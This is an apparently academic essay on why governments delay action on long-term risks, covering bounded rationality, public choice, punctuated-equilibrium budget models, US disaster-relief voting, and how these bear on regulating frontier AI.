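# Political institutions, bounded rationality and the governance of long-term technological risk

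## Bounded rationality, public choice and the risks governments put off

Political short-termism is the unwillingness of governments to make sacrifices now for larger benefits later. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly through pensions, public debt, natural disasters and the environment. It now also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers usually offer four causes: people in government have limited attention, politicians answer to voters at the next election, industries lobby against rules that would cost them money, and the design of agencies and laws can make early action difficult, or easy to undo.

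All four start from the way protective policies spread their costs and benefits over time. The costs fall now, on people who can see them, while the benefits come later, are uncertain, and consist of harm that does not happen. A clear example is preparedness spending, which is money spent before a disaster to prevent or reduce harm, rather than on relief afterwards. A health minister who buys masks for a future epidemic pays for them out of this year's budget, in competition with hospitals that have patients in them. If the epidemic never comes, the masks look like waste. If it comes and the masks help, nobody can identify the people they kept from falling ill. An unused stockpile may therefore have been sensible insurance or an overreaction, depending on what officials could reasonably have believed about the danger when they bought it.

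### Limited attention

Bounded rationality is decision-making by people and organisations with limited information, time and attention, who settle for options that seem good enough. The American social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s. He was arguing against the textbook model, in which a decision-maker lists every option, assigns probabilities and values to the outcomes, and picks the best. In Simon's account, people set a standard for an acceptable result, consider options one after another, and stop at the first that meets it. He called this "satisficing". People lower the standard if nothing meets it and raise it if good options are easy to find. A ministry that satisfices checks whether its emergency plan meets the standard officials set after the last emergency, and moves on if it does. This is not foolish, but it means officials do not examine a danger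 that nobody has listed.

More information does not necessarily help, because attention is scarce. *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) starts from Simon's 1971 remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". It distinguishes goal-directed attention, where people choose what to study by what they expect to gain from it, from stimulus-driven attention, which surprising and vivid events capture whether or not they matter most. Governments show both kinds, the first when an audit office works through a plan and the second when a cabinet responds to an explosion. Scarce attention also contributes to institutional friction, the costs of reaching a decision (votes, vetoes, bargaining) that delay a government's response to new information. Some scholars attribute punctuated equilibrium, a pattern of long policy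 stability broken by short bursts of large change, to this friction.

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a related habit, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people thought the first position was more common for most of them, presumably because words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. If people judge public risks this way, they will underrate a danger that has no recent example and overrate one that was on the news last week, so a government that follows public opinion will do too little for years and then, quite possibly, too much.

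### What one voter gains from knowing more

Public choice theory studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists respond to their own incentives. Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), one of its founding works, makes the argument for rational ignorance, which is that a voter may reasonably decide not to study an issue because one vote almost never changes the result.

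A sum with invented but plausible figures shows the size of the effect. Let *B* be what the voter personally gains if the better of two candidates wins, say $5,000 over a term. Let *q* be the improvement in the voter's chance of picking that candidate after ten hours of reading, say from 50 to 90 per cent, or 0.4. Let *p* be the chance that this one vote decides the election, say one in ten million, which is realistic for a close state in a US presidential race. The reading is then worth

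*p* × *q* × *B* = 0.0000001 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $0.0002,

or a fiftieth of a cent. If the voter values an hour at $20, the reading costs $200, a million times as much. As Balles and colleagues put Downs's conclusion, people save their effort for private decisions, where their choice settles the outcome, and pick up politics as a by-product of the news or of those private decisions.

The result depends heavily on *B*. If the voter cares about other people, and the better candidate would leave each of 300 million citizens $100 better off, *B* becomes $30 billion and the same ten hours are worth $1,200. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made this point in 2007 to explain why people vote at all. Rational ignorance is therefore predicted much less strongly for public-spirited voters than for selfish ones. Long-term protection relies on public-spirited voters, since many of its beneficiaries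 are strangers or not yet born.

Voters' ignorance matters because it affects politicians' incentives. Tyler John, a philosopher then at Rutgers University, argued in a talk early in the COVID-19 pandemic that voters save effort by judging governments on the very recent past. This gives politicians a reason to prefer results that are visible before an election. The mechanism is plausible, but it requires voters to reward disaster relief more than prevention, and whether they do varies by place and type of disaster.

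### Who organises, and for what

Elections are only one way to influence government. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups act on a common interest and others do not. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing. A member will therefore fund a whole campaign only if their own share of the gain exceeds its cost.

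A safety rule might cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $10 each to 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But if a $10 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of blocking the rule by 20 percentage points, it would be worth $20 million to each company, and a single company would pay for it even if the other four did nothing. An equally effective campaign for the rule would be worth $2 to each citizen. The companies are a concentrated interest, a few parties that each have much at stake, and they organise more easily than a diffuse interest such as the public, whose many members each have little at stake.

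Olson thought that large groups could still organise if they offered members something that outsiders could not have, or if they could compel people to join, as some trade unions did. This does not easily explain the environmental organisations that grew up after 1965, since many of their members get little more than a magazine. They exist partly because foundations, governments and rich donors often pay to start such groups, as the political scientist Jack Walker found in the 1980s. These patrons can speak for people who cannot organise, including future generations, but the patrons choose what to say on their behalf.

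George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) extended the argument from legislatures to regulators. He proposed that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or fixing prices. He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from road haulage. Regulatory capture now usually means steering a regulator or a rule towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Both parts of that definition need proof, because a rule that a company asked for may still be a good one.

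Concentrated interests do not always win, as laws on car safety and air pollution show. The political scientist James Q. Wilson addressed this in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by sorting policies by who expects to lose and who expects to gain.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides bargain, as employers and unions do over labour law | Client politics: a small group gains and the rest hardly notice, as when airline regulation sheltered existing carriers |
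| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: a determined advocate mobilises the public against an organised industry, as with car safety | Majoritarian politics: most people expect both to pay and to gain, as with old-age pensions |

Most rules against technological risk belong to entrepreneurial politics, and so would a rule requiring a handful of frontier AI developers to test their models. Wilson thought such rules were possible, but they need someone, often a legislator or a campaigner, who can use a scandal or a disaster to turn a diffuse interest into political pressure, as Ralph Nader did with American cars in the mid-1960s. On this account, laws will come late and in bursts, and the industry will recover its influence once public interest has moved on. Wilson's categories depend on the costs and benefits people perceive, so companies can present a rule that costs them money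 as a cost to everyone.

### When governments do invest in the long term

Alan Jacobs, a political scientist, asked why some governments do impose costs now for later benefits. *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) compares pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over roughly a century. Canada's 1997 reform, for example, raised contributions from below 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003 to build up a fund for pensions due decades later. Jacobs concluded that such an investment requires all three of the following conditions. Politicians must expect to survive the anger of those who pay (electoral safety), believe that the policy will produce a larger benefit in the end (expected returns), and have the means to get it past organised groups that would rather have someone else pay (institutional capacity).

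Even ministers who are safe in office and free of lobbyists may decline to act if they doubt the returns, because they doubt that the policy would work or that a later government would keep it. A commitment device addresses only the second doubt, by using a law or institution to make it harder for the current government or its successors to abandon a long-term policy.

Doubt about returns can also be justified, so delay alone is poor evidence of short-termism. Suppose an accident has a 10 per cent chance of happening in thirty years and would cause $50 billion of damage, and a programme that costs $1 billion today would halve that damage. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $2.5 billion. Governments discount future benefits, partly because the money could earn a return elsewhere and partly because later generations will probably be richer. At 3 per cent a year the benefit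 is worth $1.03 billion now, slightly more than the programme costs. At 5 per cent it is worth $0.58 billion, and a conscientious government would reject the programme.

John separates two practices that are often both called "discounting". Giving a benefit less weight because it may never arrive is rational, and the remedy, where there is one, is better information. Pure time preference means giving it less weight merely because it lies in the future. One can add a third, political case, in which a minister accepts a 3 per cent discount rate, knows that the programme is worth its cost at that rate, and refuses because the costs fall before the election. In what follows, short-termism means delay that a government's own estimates do not justify. Waiting for better evidence does not count, unless the harm would be irreversible by the time the evidence came in or nobody is trying to collect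 it.

### In what sense AI is a long-term risk

Climate change and nuclear waste are long-term risks because much of their harm lies decades ahead. The timing of harms from AI is disputed. Some, such as fraud and discrimination, are already occurring. Others, such as the loss of human control over AI systems, have no precedent, and informed people's estimates of when they will occur range from next year to never. AI nevertheless poses the same political problem as climate change and nuclear waste, because precautions cost identifiable companies money now, while their benefit, if they work, is the absence of an abstract and contested harm.

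The pace of change in AI is different, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures it through the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that takes a person two hours. This does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour piece of an ordinary job, where people draw on context that the test tasks leave out.

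In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, horizons will grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two years, the length of a term in the US House of Representatives. A legislature that takes two years to pass a bill would then be regulating technology very different from what its first hearings described.

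The growth rate of these time horizons looks reliable. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

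Forecasters close to the data have also had trouble predicting progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. If a working week means about 40 hours, the November result, measured on an enlarged set of tasks, is well above the original guess. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed that length.

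A more serious doubt concerns work that cannot be marked automatically. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about eighteen months at METR's rate. Naam reports that the gap is widening, which would put practical ability further behind the chart each year. Legislators therefore face a fast and fairly reliable trend in work that can be marked automatically,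 but a much less certain one in the abilities that most jobs and most of the feared harms would require.

### How much priority the long-term risk deserves

People who study AI disagree about which of its risks governments are too slow to address. The most urgent position rests on AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating research at one of the leading developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz infers that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI without people setting the pace, may be less than a year away. He thinks it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly, but allows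 that the estimates may be wrong or that unforeseen obstacles may appear. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. Anthropic, citing commercial confidentiality, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what they had seen. A parliament that wanted to form its own view would start from a worse position than METR did.

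AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, wants to prioritise the AI systems already in use. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to the reasons others give for prioritising them. They criticise determinism, because people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop seeing it as something a society could choose to avoid. They also object to the false precision of multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future people. The product outweighs any present injustice, yet the 1 per cent comes from polling experts about an event without precedent. They add that such calculations appear neutral but give little weight to rights and dignity, which are hard to quantify, and that a focus on distant catastrophe suits AI companies because it threatens no current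 business.

The objection about endless future people is a good one against arguments that depend on those people, but it does not apply to Mowshowitz, who is concerned with people alive now and also writes that the developers could stop or that others could stop them. The remaining disagreement is largely factual and concerns how likely severe harm is in the next few years. Even if that were settled, the point about rights would still hold, because a government under time pressure might sacrifice accountability for speed. Loi and colleagues also describe a causal chain that calculations of extinction risk tend to leave out, in which rights violations weaken democracy and a weakened democracy cannot coordinate against any large threat.

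Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit their effects. They report that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research, and they see a growing gap between AI performance on such work and on tasks with checkable answers. They therefore argue that making models behave as intended is only one of several defences, and that the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

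If they are right, legislatures have more time than METR's doubling rate implies, because the timing depends on how fast organisations adopt AI rather than how fast models improve. The exception would be a harm that needs no wide adoption, such as a loss of control inside a single developer. Resilience is also politically difficult because governments must pay for preparedness now and nobody sees the benefit, so they are liable to neglect it for the same reasons they neglect flood defences. Advocates of accountability for present systems have an advantage here, because they can point to people who have already been harmed.

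### What would count as evidence for each cause

A slow or weak response could result from any of the four causes, or from a reasonable judgement that the danger was small. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which one cause varied and the others stayed roughly the same.

If limited attention explains why governments put off risks, they should respond more to a risk's prominence than to its size. They would ignore a clear warning that arrives when they are busy with other matters, and act after a vivid event that gave experts no new information. Overreactions are useful evidence for this explanation because lobbying for less regulation cannot account for them. A case in which ministers discussed a warning at length and then did nothing counts against limited attention as the cause.

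If electoral incentives lead governments to put off prevention, policy should vary with the timing of elections and from place to place. Voters would have to reward relief or punish the costs of prevention, and politicians would have to behave differently when they hold safe seats, are retiring or are far from an election. Opinion polls are weak evidence, because people can support a policy in a survey without letting it affect their vote.

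Spending on lobbying shows that an industry cared about a policy, not that it succeeded in changing it. Lobbyists also spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them. The evidence of influence is stronger when a bill's text changes in the direction an industry asked for, after it asked, and against what the sponsors or the public wanted. It is stronger still when an industry's interests change, for instance because it has found a profitable substitute for a dangerous product, and government policy then changes while the science and public opinion stay the same. Balles and colleagues point out that inattentive voters give well-funded groups more room, so lobbying and limited attention may often work together, and a single case can support both explanations.

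The design of agencies and laws is the hardest of the four to isolate, because politicians choose the design and may choose a weak one on purpose. The most informative comparisons are between cases with the same risk but different rules, such as one agency before and after a reform, or two jurisdictions that face the same technology with different powers. Preemption, the displacement of US state laws by federal law, matters for these comparisons because it determines which legislatures may act. A new institution has made a difference if officials or ministers did something difficult that they would otherwise have avoided, and kept doing it after the institution's creators had left office.

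## Limited attention: what US federal budgets show

Every year, Congress decides programme by programme which parts of the federal budget to change. Budget records cover decades and nearly everything the government does, so they allow a broader test of limited attention than any single disaster could. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) worked out what pattern of budget changes a government would produce if it weighed its information evenly, and compared that pattern with the real one. Their theory, disproportionate information processing, is that officials respond too little to most signals and too much to a few.

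Like Simon, Jones and Baumgartner treat attention as scarcer than information. *The Politics of Attention* (2005), their book from the same research, explains why information is so plentiful in politics. Lobbyists, agencies and researchers all have reasons to supply it, and Congress has its own offices to provide information so that it does not have to rely on the executive branch.

### The pattern an attentive government would leave

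The theory they wanted to replace was incrementalism, which Charles Lindblom, Aaron Wildavsky and others developed from the late 1950s. Officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly, so that

*P*(this year) = *P*(last year) + *e*,

where *P* is the policy, such as a programme's budget, and *e* is the adjustment. Many separate influences go into each adjustment. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, even when the separate influences do not follow one. Most changes would then be moderate, and huge ones would almost never happen. Steady growth makes no difference to this. A typical US programme has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1947, which moves the centre of the curve without changing its shape.

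A government that reacts to events would produce the same curve if it watched several indicators of each problem and responded in proportion to their total. An analyst assessing a hostile state, for example, might follow its troop movements, weapons tests, trade and official speeches. If one of these rises sharply while the others stay the same, the total rises by a much smaller percentage.

People rarely follow so many indicators at once. Jones and Baumgartner think officials focus on one and change course only when something they have ignored becomes impossible to overlook. Their example is Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where US soldiers abused detainees. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared in 2004. Groupthink, in which officials keep their doubts to themselves for the sake of agreement, can lead a whole department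 to focus on the same indicator.

### What the budgets look like

Kurtosis measures how far a set of changes consists of tiny and extreme ones, with few in between. To calculate it, one takes each change's distance from the average, divides it by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), raises the result to the fourth power, and averages over all the changes. The fourth power gives extreme cases great weight. If Congress leaves 98 of 100 programmes alone, raises one by 10 per cent and cuts another by 10 per cent, the kurtosis is 50. If it raises half by 10 per cent and cuts the other half by 10 per cent, the kurtosis is 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

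Jones and Baumgartner plotted inflation-adjusted annual changes in US budget authority, the legal permission Congress gives agencies to commit money, from 1947 to 2003. The chart has a tall peak of very small changes, few moderate ones, and long tails of very large ones. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) reported a kurtosis of 66 for 3,106 annual changes in 62 spending categories. *Explaining Punctuations* extends the chart to 2009, and the shape is the same.

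Punctuated equilibrium, an idea Baumgartner and Jones set out in 1993, would produce this shape. They drew partly on the history of pesticides and nuclear power in the United States. A small circle of officials, legislators and interested groups usually runs a policy area and ignores whatever it considers irrelevant. The people in charge of American farm policy, for example, long ignored the environmental effects of pesticides because they were trying to raise production. While that circle is in control, policy barely changes. If outsiders manage to redefine the issue, attention draws in new participants, who attract more attention, and policy can change a great deal before it settles again.

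### Producing the pattern in a simulation

To test whether uneven attention could create fat tails, Jones and Baumgartner generated five random indicators with 10,000 values each, and distorted them so that none followed a bell curve. When they weighted all five equally, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly that of a normal distribution. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, kurtosis rose to 5.65. They attribute the rise to the weights alone, but it also depends on the heavily weighted indicator, because the total takes a similar shape. If that indicator had been bell-shaped, the total would have stayed close to normal. Jones and Baumgartner accept this and say that a decision-maker who happened to pick such an indicator would be lucky.

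Jones and Baumgartner then added institutional friction. They assumed that the difficulty of reaching a decision suppresses responses to weak signals but can amplify responses to strong ones, because people who would normally resist may join a bandwagon. Cubing a number has a similar effect, since 0.5 becomes 0.125 and 2 becomes 8. They cubed 10,000 normally distributed inputs once to represent the limits of human attention, then cubed the results to represent institutional friction. Kurtosis rose from 3 to 36.3 after the first cubing and to 977 after the second.

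Only the direction of these changes is informative. The choice of a cube was arbitrary, as they say, and cubing distorts the data so strongly that the rarest values dominate the calculation. A sample of 10,000 misses most of those values. With an unlimited sample, the two figures would be about 46 and 187,000.

### How neglected pressure builds up

None of these simulations accounts for what happened earlier, but real problems often get worse when governments neglect them. Jones and Baumgartner therefore worked with the political scientist James Stimson to build a model that runs through time. In each period, the government receives a signal, *S*, which represents new evidence that policy should change. The threshold *C* is the amount of pressure needed to overcome friction. Below the threshold, the government responds to only a fraction of the signal, λ (lambda), called efficiency. At λ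 = 0 there is gridlock, and at λ = 1 there is no friction. An amplification factor, β (beta), scales every response up or down. Any part of the signal that the government doesn't respond to carries over to the next period, although a signal in the opposite direction can cancel it, as when a problem subsides.

The article is inconsistent about what happens when pressure crosses the threshold. In the text, ignored information accumulates and then produces a lurch, but in a footnote's formula the government responds only to the current signal. The example here follows the text and assumes that the government finally responds to all the accumulated pressure.

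Let *C* = 1, λ = 0.2 and β = 1, with a signal of 0.3 every year. In the first year the pressure is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the response is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the remaining 0.24 carries over. The next two years add 0.24 each, which brings the backlog to 0.72. The fourth signal raises the pressure to 1.02, which is above the threshold, so the government responds with 1.02. The table compares this with a signal that starts at 0.3 and doubles each year.

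| Year | Steady signal | Pressure | Response | Doubling signal | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

With the steady signal, the fourth response is seventeen times the third, although the new evidence that year was no stronger than before. The responses over the four years add up to 1.2, the sum of the signals, so the government appears to have overreacted only if the fourth year is viewed alone. Under the footnote's formula, the fourth response would be only 0.3, and the government would not respond to the backlog of 0.72 that year.

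The doubling signal crosses the threshold a year earlier than the steady one. From then on, each new signal exceeds the threshold by itself, so the government keeps up. This result is too optimistic because responses in the model take effect immediately. If a law takes a year to work, the response of 1.92 that the government chose in year three takes effect just as a new signal of 2.4 arrives. In the steady case, the same delay adds only 0.3. Friction therefore does more damage when a problem grows quickly, even though the government notices it sooner.

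Jones and Baumgartner ran the model for a million periods with normally distributed signals. Fat tails appeared whenever friction was appreciable, became more pronounced as *C* rose, and vanished at λ = 1. A run with *C* = 3 and λ = 0.4 looked much like the US budget chart, though they judged the real peak to be sharper and the real tails fatter. They concluded that friction alone "cannot fully account for budget distributions". The run's kurtosis was 371, against 66 for the actual budgets, so the two distributions are similar only in general shape.

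### Other explanations for the same pattern

Jones and Baumgartner argue that fat tails alone are a sign of disproportionate information processing. This inference is too strong. The central limit theorem applies to sums, and pooling the changes in many programmes on one chart does not add them together. Suppose that nine programmes in ten have normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and that the tenth, perhaps a fund for disaster relief, has normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25, even though every programme follows a bell curve.

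The *Referee report for "Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective"* raises a related objection. It describes a simulation of 50 independent, normally distributed draws for 19 categories. When the average rose over time and the variance stayed constant, the pooled data had a kurtosis of between 50 and 100, even though the process that generated them had no punctuation. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium*, a conference paper, tests for several such artefacts in the US federal budget and finds that excluding potentially misleading series makes little difference to the overall shape. A few odd accounts are therefore unlikely to explain that shape, but excluding them does not remove differences in volatility among the remaining series. Kaplaner and Steinebach, in *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, would replace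 kurtosis with the Gini coefficient, which is better known as a measure of income inequality.

Researchers have found similar fat tails in budget changes in Britain, Germany, France, Canada, Denmark and Belgium, and in American cities and Texas school districts. In French records that go back to 1820, the pattern was nearly as strong after researchers left out periods of war and foreign occupation, so major shocks are not the main explanation there.

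Baumgartner and colleagues also compared institutions within each country. They reasoned that all parts of a government face the same events, so differences between them must come from how they work. If friction causes punctuation, punctuation should be most visible where agreement is hardest to reach. They measured punctuation with L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to single extreme cases. A normal distribution has an L-kurtosis of about 0.12.

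Budgets stand out in all three countries studied, scoring between 0.43 and 0.54 in the United States and Denmark and 0.64 in Belgium, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for election results. The stages between elections and budgets fit the theory less well. A US executive order needs one signature, while a statute normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president, yet both score 0.25, the same as presidential elections. Some of the gap between budgets and the other American series may come from differences in what the data measure. The budget data cover money in 62 categories, while other series cover, for example, the share of laws or hearings in each of 19.

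Denmark has a single-chamber parliament and strong parties, so its similarity to the United States suggests that the American system of vetoes is not the main cause. Baumgartner and colleagues point to human cognitive limits, which every government shares. But governments also have long-term contracts, elections and organised lobbies in common. Baumgartner and colleagues cite one small piece of evidence on elections, a count by Peter John and Will Jennings of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities that British governments announced in the Queen's Speech. Only six came in the first year of a new government. Large shifts therefore do not require a new government, but the count cannot show that elections are unimportant unless we also know what proportion of all years were first years.

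Even a perfect fit would not identify the cause, because *C* can represent anything that delays a response. It could equally be inattention, an industry that blocks a bill until a scandal makes resistance too damaging, or a second chamber that uses its veto. The model that runs over time leaves out inattention. Jones and Baumgartner gave it the signals that a fully attentive government would receive, and it still produced fat tails.

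Large shifts can also happen where friction is low. Baumgartner and colleagues found that media coverage is punctuated even though editors can easily change subject, and they suggest that governments may follow fads much as investors do in a bubble. *A Really Simple Explanation of Policy Punctuations?* (Prange and Serritzlew, 2012) examines interdependence, in which a change to one policy affects others. The budget record is good evidence that governments commonly do little for years and then a great deal at once, but researchers need evidence from decision-makers to find out whether inattention is the reason.

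### Attention and AI policy

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, collected evidence of that kind in North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, five before it published an AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They added bounded rationality to their original framework because the first interviewees kept describing decisions that depended on whatever knowledge, staff and time they had.

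The interviews contain a good deal of what Simon called satisficing. One member described looking for other states that had already tried something. Another said the council had paced some commitments because the officials who would carry out the plans were overwhelmed. In the documents from elsewhere, Vermont's task force similarly recorded that it had too little time to determine which AI applications state agencies should use.

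Gaikwad and colleagues use these limits to help explain which AI measures North Carolina adopted first. State agencies must keep inventories of the AI systems they use, which an existing office can do. They must also notify people whom those systems may affect, but the policy gives those people no right to enforce the requirement. AI-specific procedures for challenging or correcting a decision, which would require new staff and legal authority, were still only recommendations in September 2026.

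The council knew that protections were missing despite the shortage of staff, since its roadmap gives every recommendation, including those on public feedback and disclosure, an owner and a completion date. The division of powers explains part of the delay. The governor could order inventories alone, but creating enforceable rights required the legislature, where two AI bills with enforcement provisions had not moved since 2025. Industry may also have contributed to the delay. One member said that the large AI providers had "enormous influence", and another heard more from a vendor than from constituents.

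The interviewees were explaining their own decisions, and lack of capacity is a more comfortable reason to give than lack of will. Gaikwad and colleagues did not interview residents, and their single report from each of the other states is too little to show how those states' policies developed. They also did not measure whether officials' attention to AI rose or fell.

An older and much weaker source also covers changes in attention over time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, and each turn represents two years. When players took strong action on AI safety early in a game, attention sometimes moved to other goals in later turns. Gruetzemacher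 and colleagues suggest that real governments might become complacent in the same way and return to AI safety only after an accident. The friction model has no such effect because a full response in it removes all the pressure, whereas the companies in the game kept developing more powerful systems after the government had acted.

Government teams also tended to work on problems from the previous generation of AI. Some were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching systems that would transform society.

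The rules of the game account for some of this. Each team may take only two policy actions per turn, which makes attention scarce by design, and the designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early. The three people who ran the sessions also helped design the game and wrote the article with one other colleague. They completed the standard written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they do not say how often attention moved on after early action. Most of the groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and non-governmental organisations, and their members did not have to answer to voters or defend a budget.

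## Voters and disaster spending in the United States

Budget records show that governments often act late and in bursts, but not how far voters are responsible. Disaster spending offers better evidence on this question because governments choose how much to spend before and after a hurricane but do not control when it arrives.

Voters who have little reason to study policy can still judge a government by what happened while it was in office, which is called retrospective voting. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1966 that this makes the electorate a fairly responsible judge. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels were more doubtful, having found in 2004 that American voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods, which no president can prevent. For long-term risks, it matters whether voters also respond to what a government did about a disaster, and whether they care if it acted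 beforehand.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It covers every US county outside Alaska, which does not report results by county. The paper uses the programme code on each item of federal spending to separate relief from preparedness. Relief included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and debris removal. Preparedness included flood control, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

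In simplified form, their model is

*V* = *a* × ln(1 + *R*) + *b* × ln(1 + *P*) + controls,

where *V* is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party, and *R* and *P* are relief and preparedness spending per person in the three years before the election. The controls include disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, and fixed effects for each county and each election. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between counties and national swings, so the estimates depend on changes within a county.

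In their fuller model, *a* was 0.454, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person therefore goes with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points. The preparedness estimate, *b*, was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra also estimate that each vote gained through disaster relief costs about $27,000. An extra 1 per cent of relief over four years costs about $122 million and gains 0.0045 percentage points of the vote, or 4,500 votes out of 100 million.

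The direction of causation is less certain than these figures suggest. A county that had given the president's party one percentage point more of the vote at the last election received 1.8 per cent more relief. The controls account for this past support, but they would not account for an administration sending money to places where its support was already rising for other reasons. In that case, the $27,000 estimate would be too low.

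### Where the $15 comes from

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by comparing the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 per cent increase in spending was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. National damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so that reduction would save $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the 1 per cent increase would cost $6.7 million. The estimated return is therefore $7.37 of avoided damage per extra dollar spent, in a single four-year cycle.

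A levee goes on working after that, though it wears out. Healy and Malhotra assumed that projects lose 6 per cent of their effect each year and that money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere. Over four years these reduce the value of the benefit by a factor of 1.26 × 1.17, or about 1.47. The total is then

7.37/1.47 + 7.37/1.47² + 7.37/1.47³ + …,

which comes to about $15.

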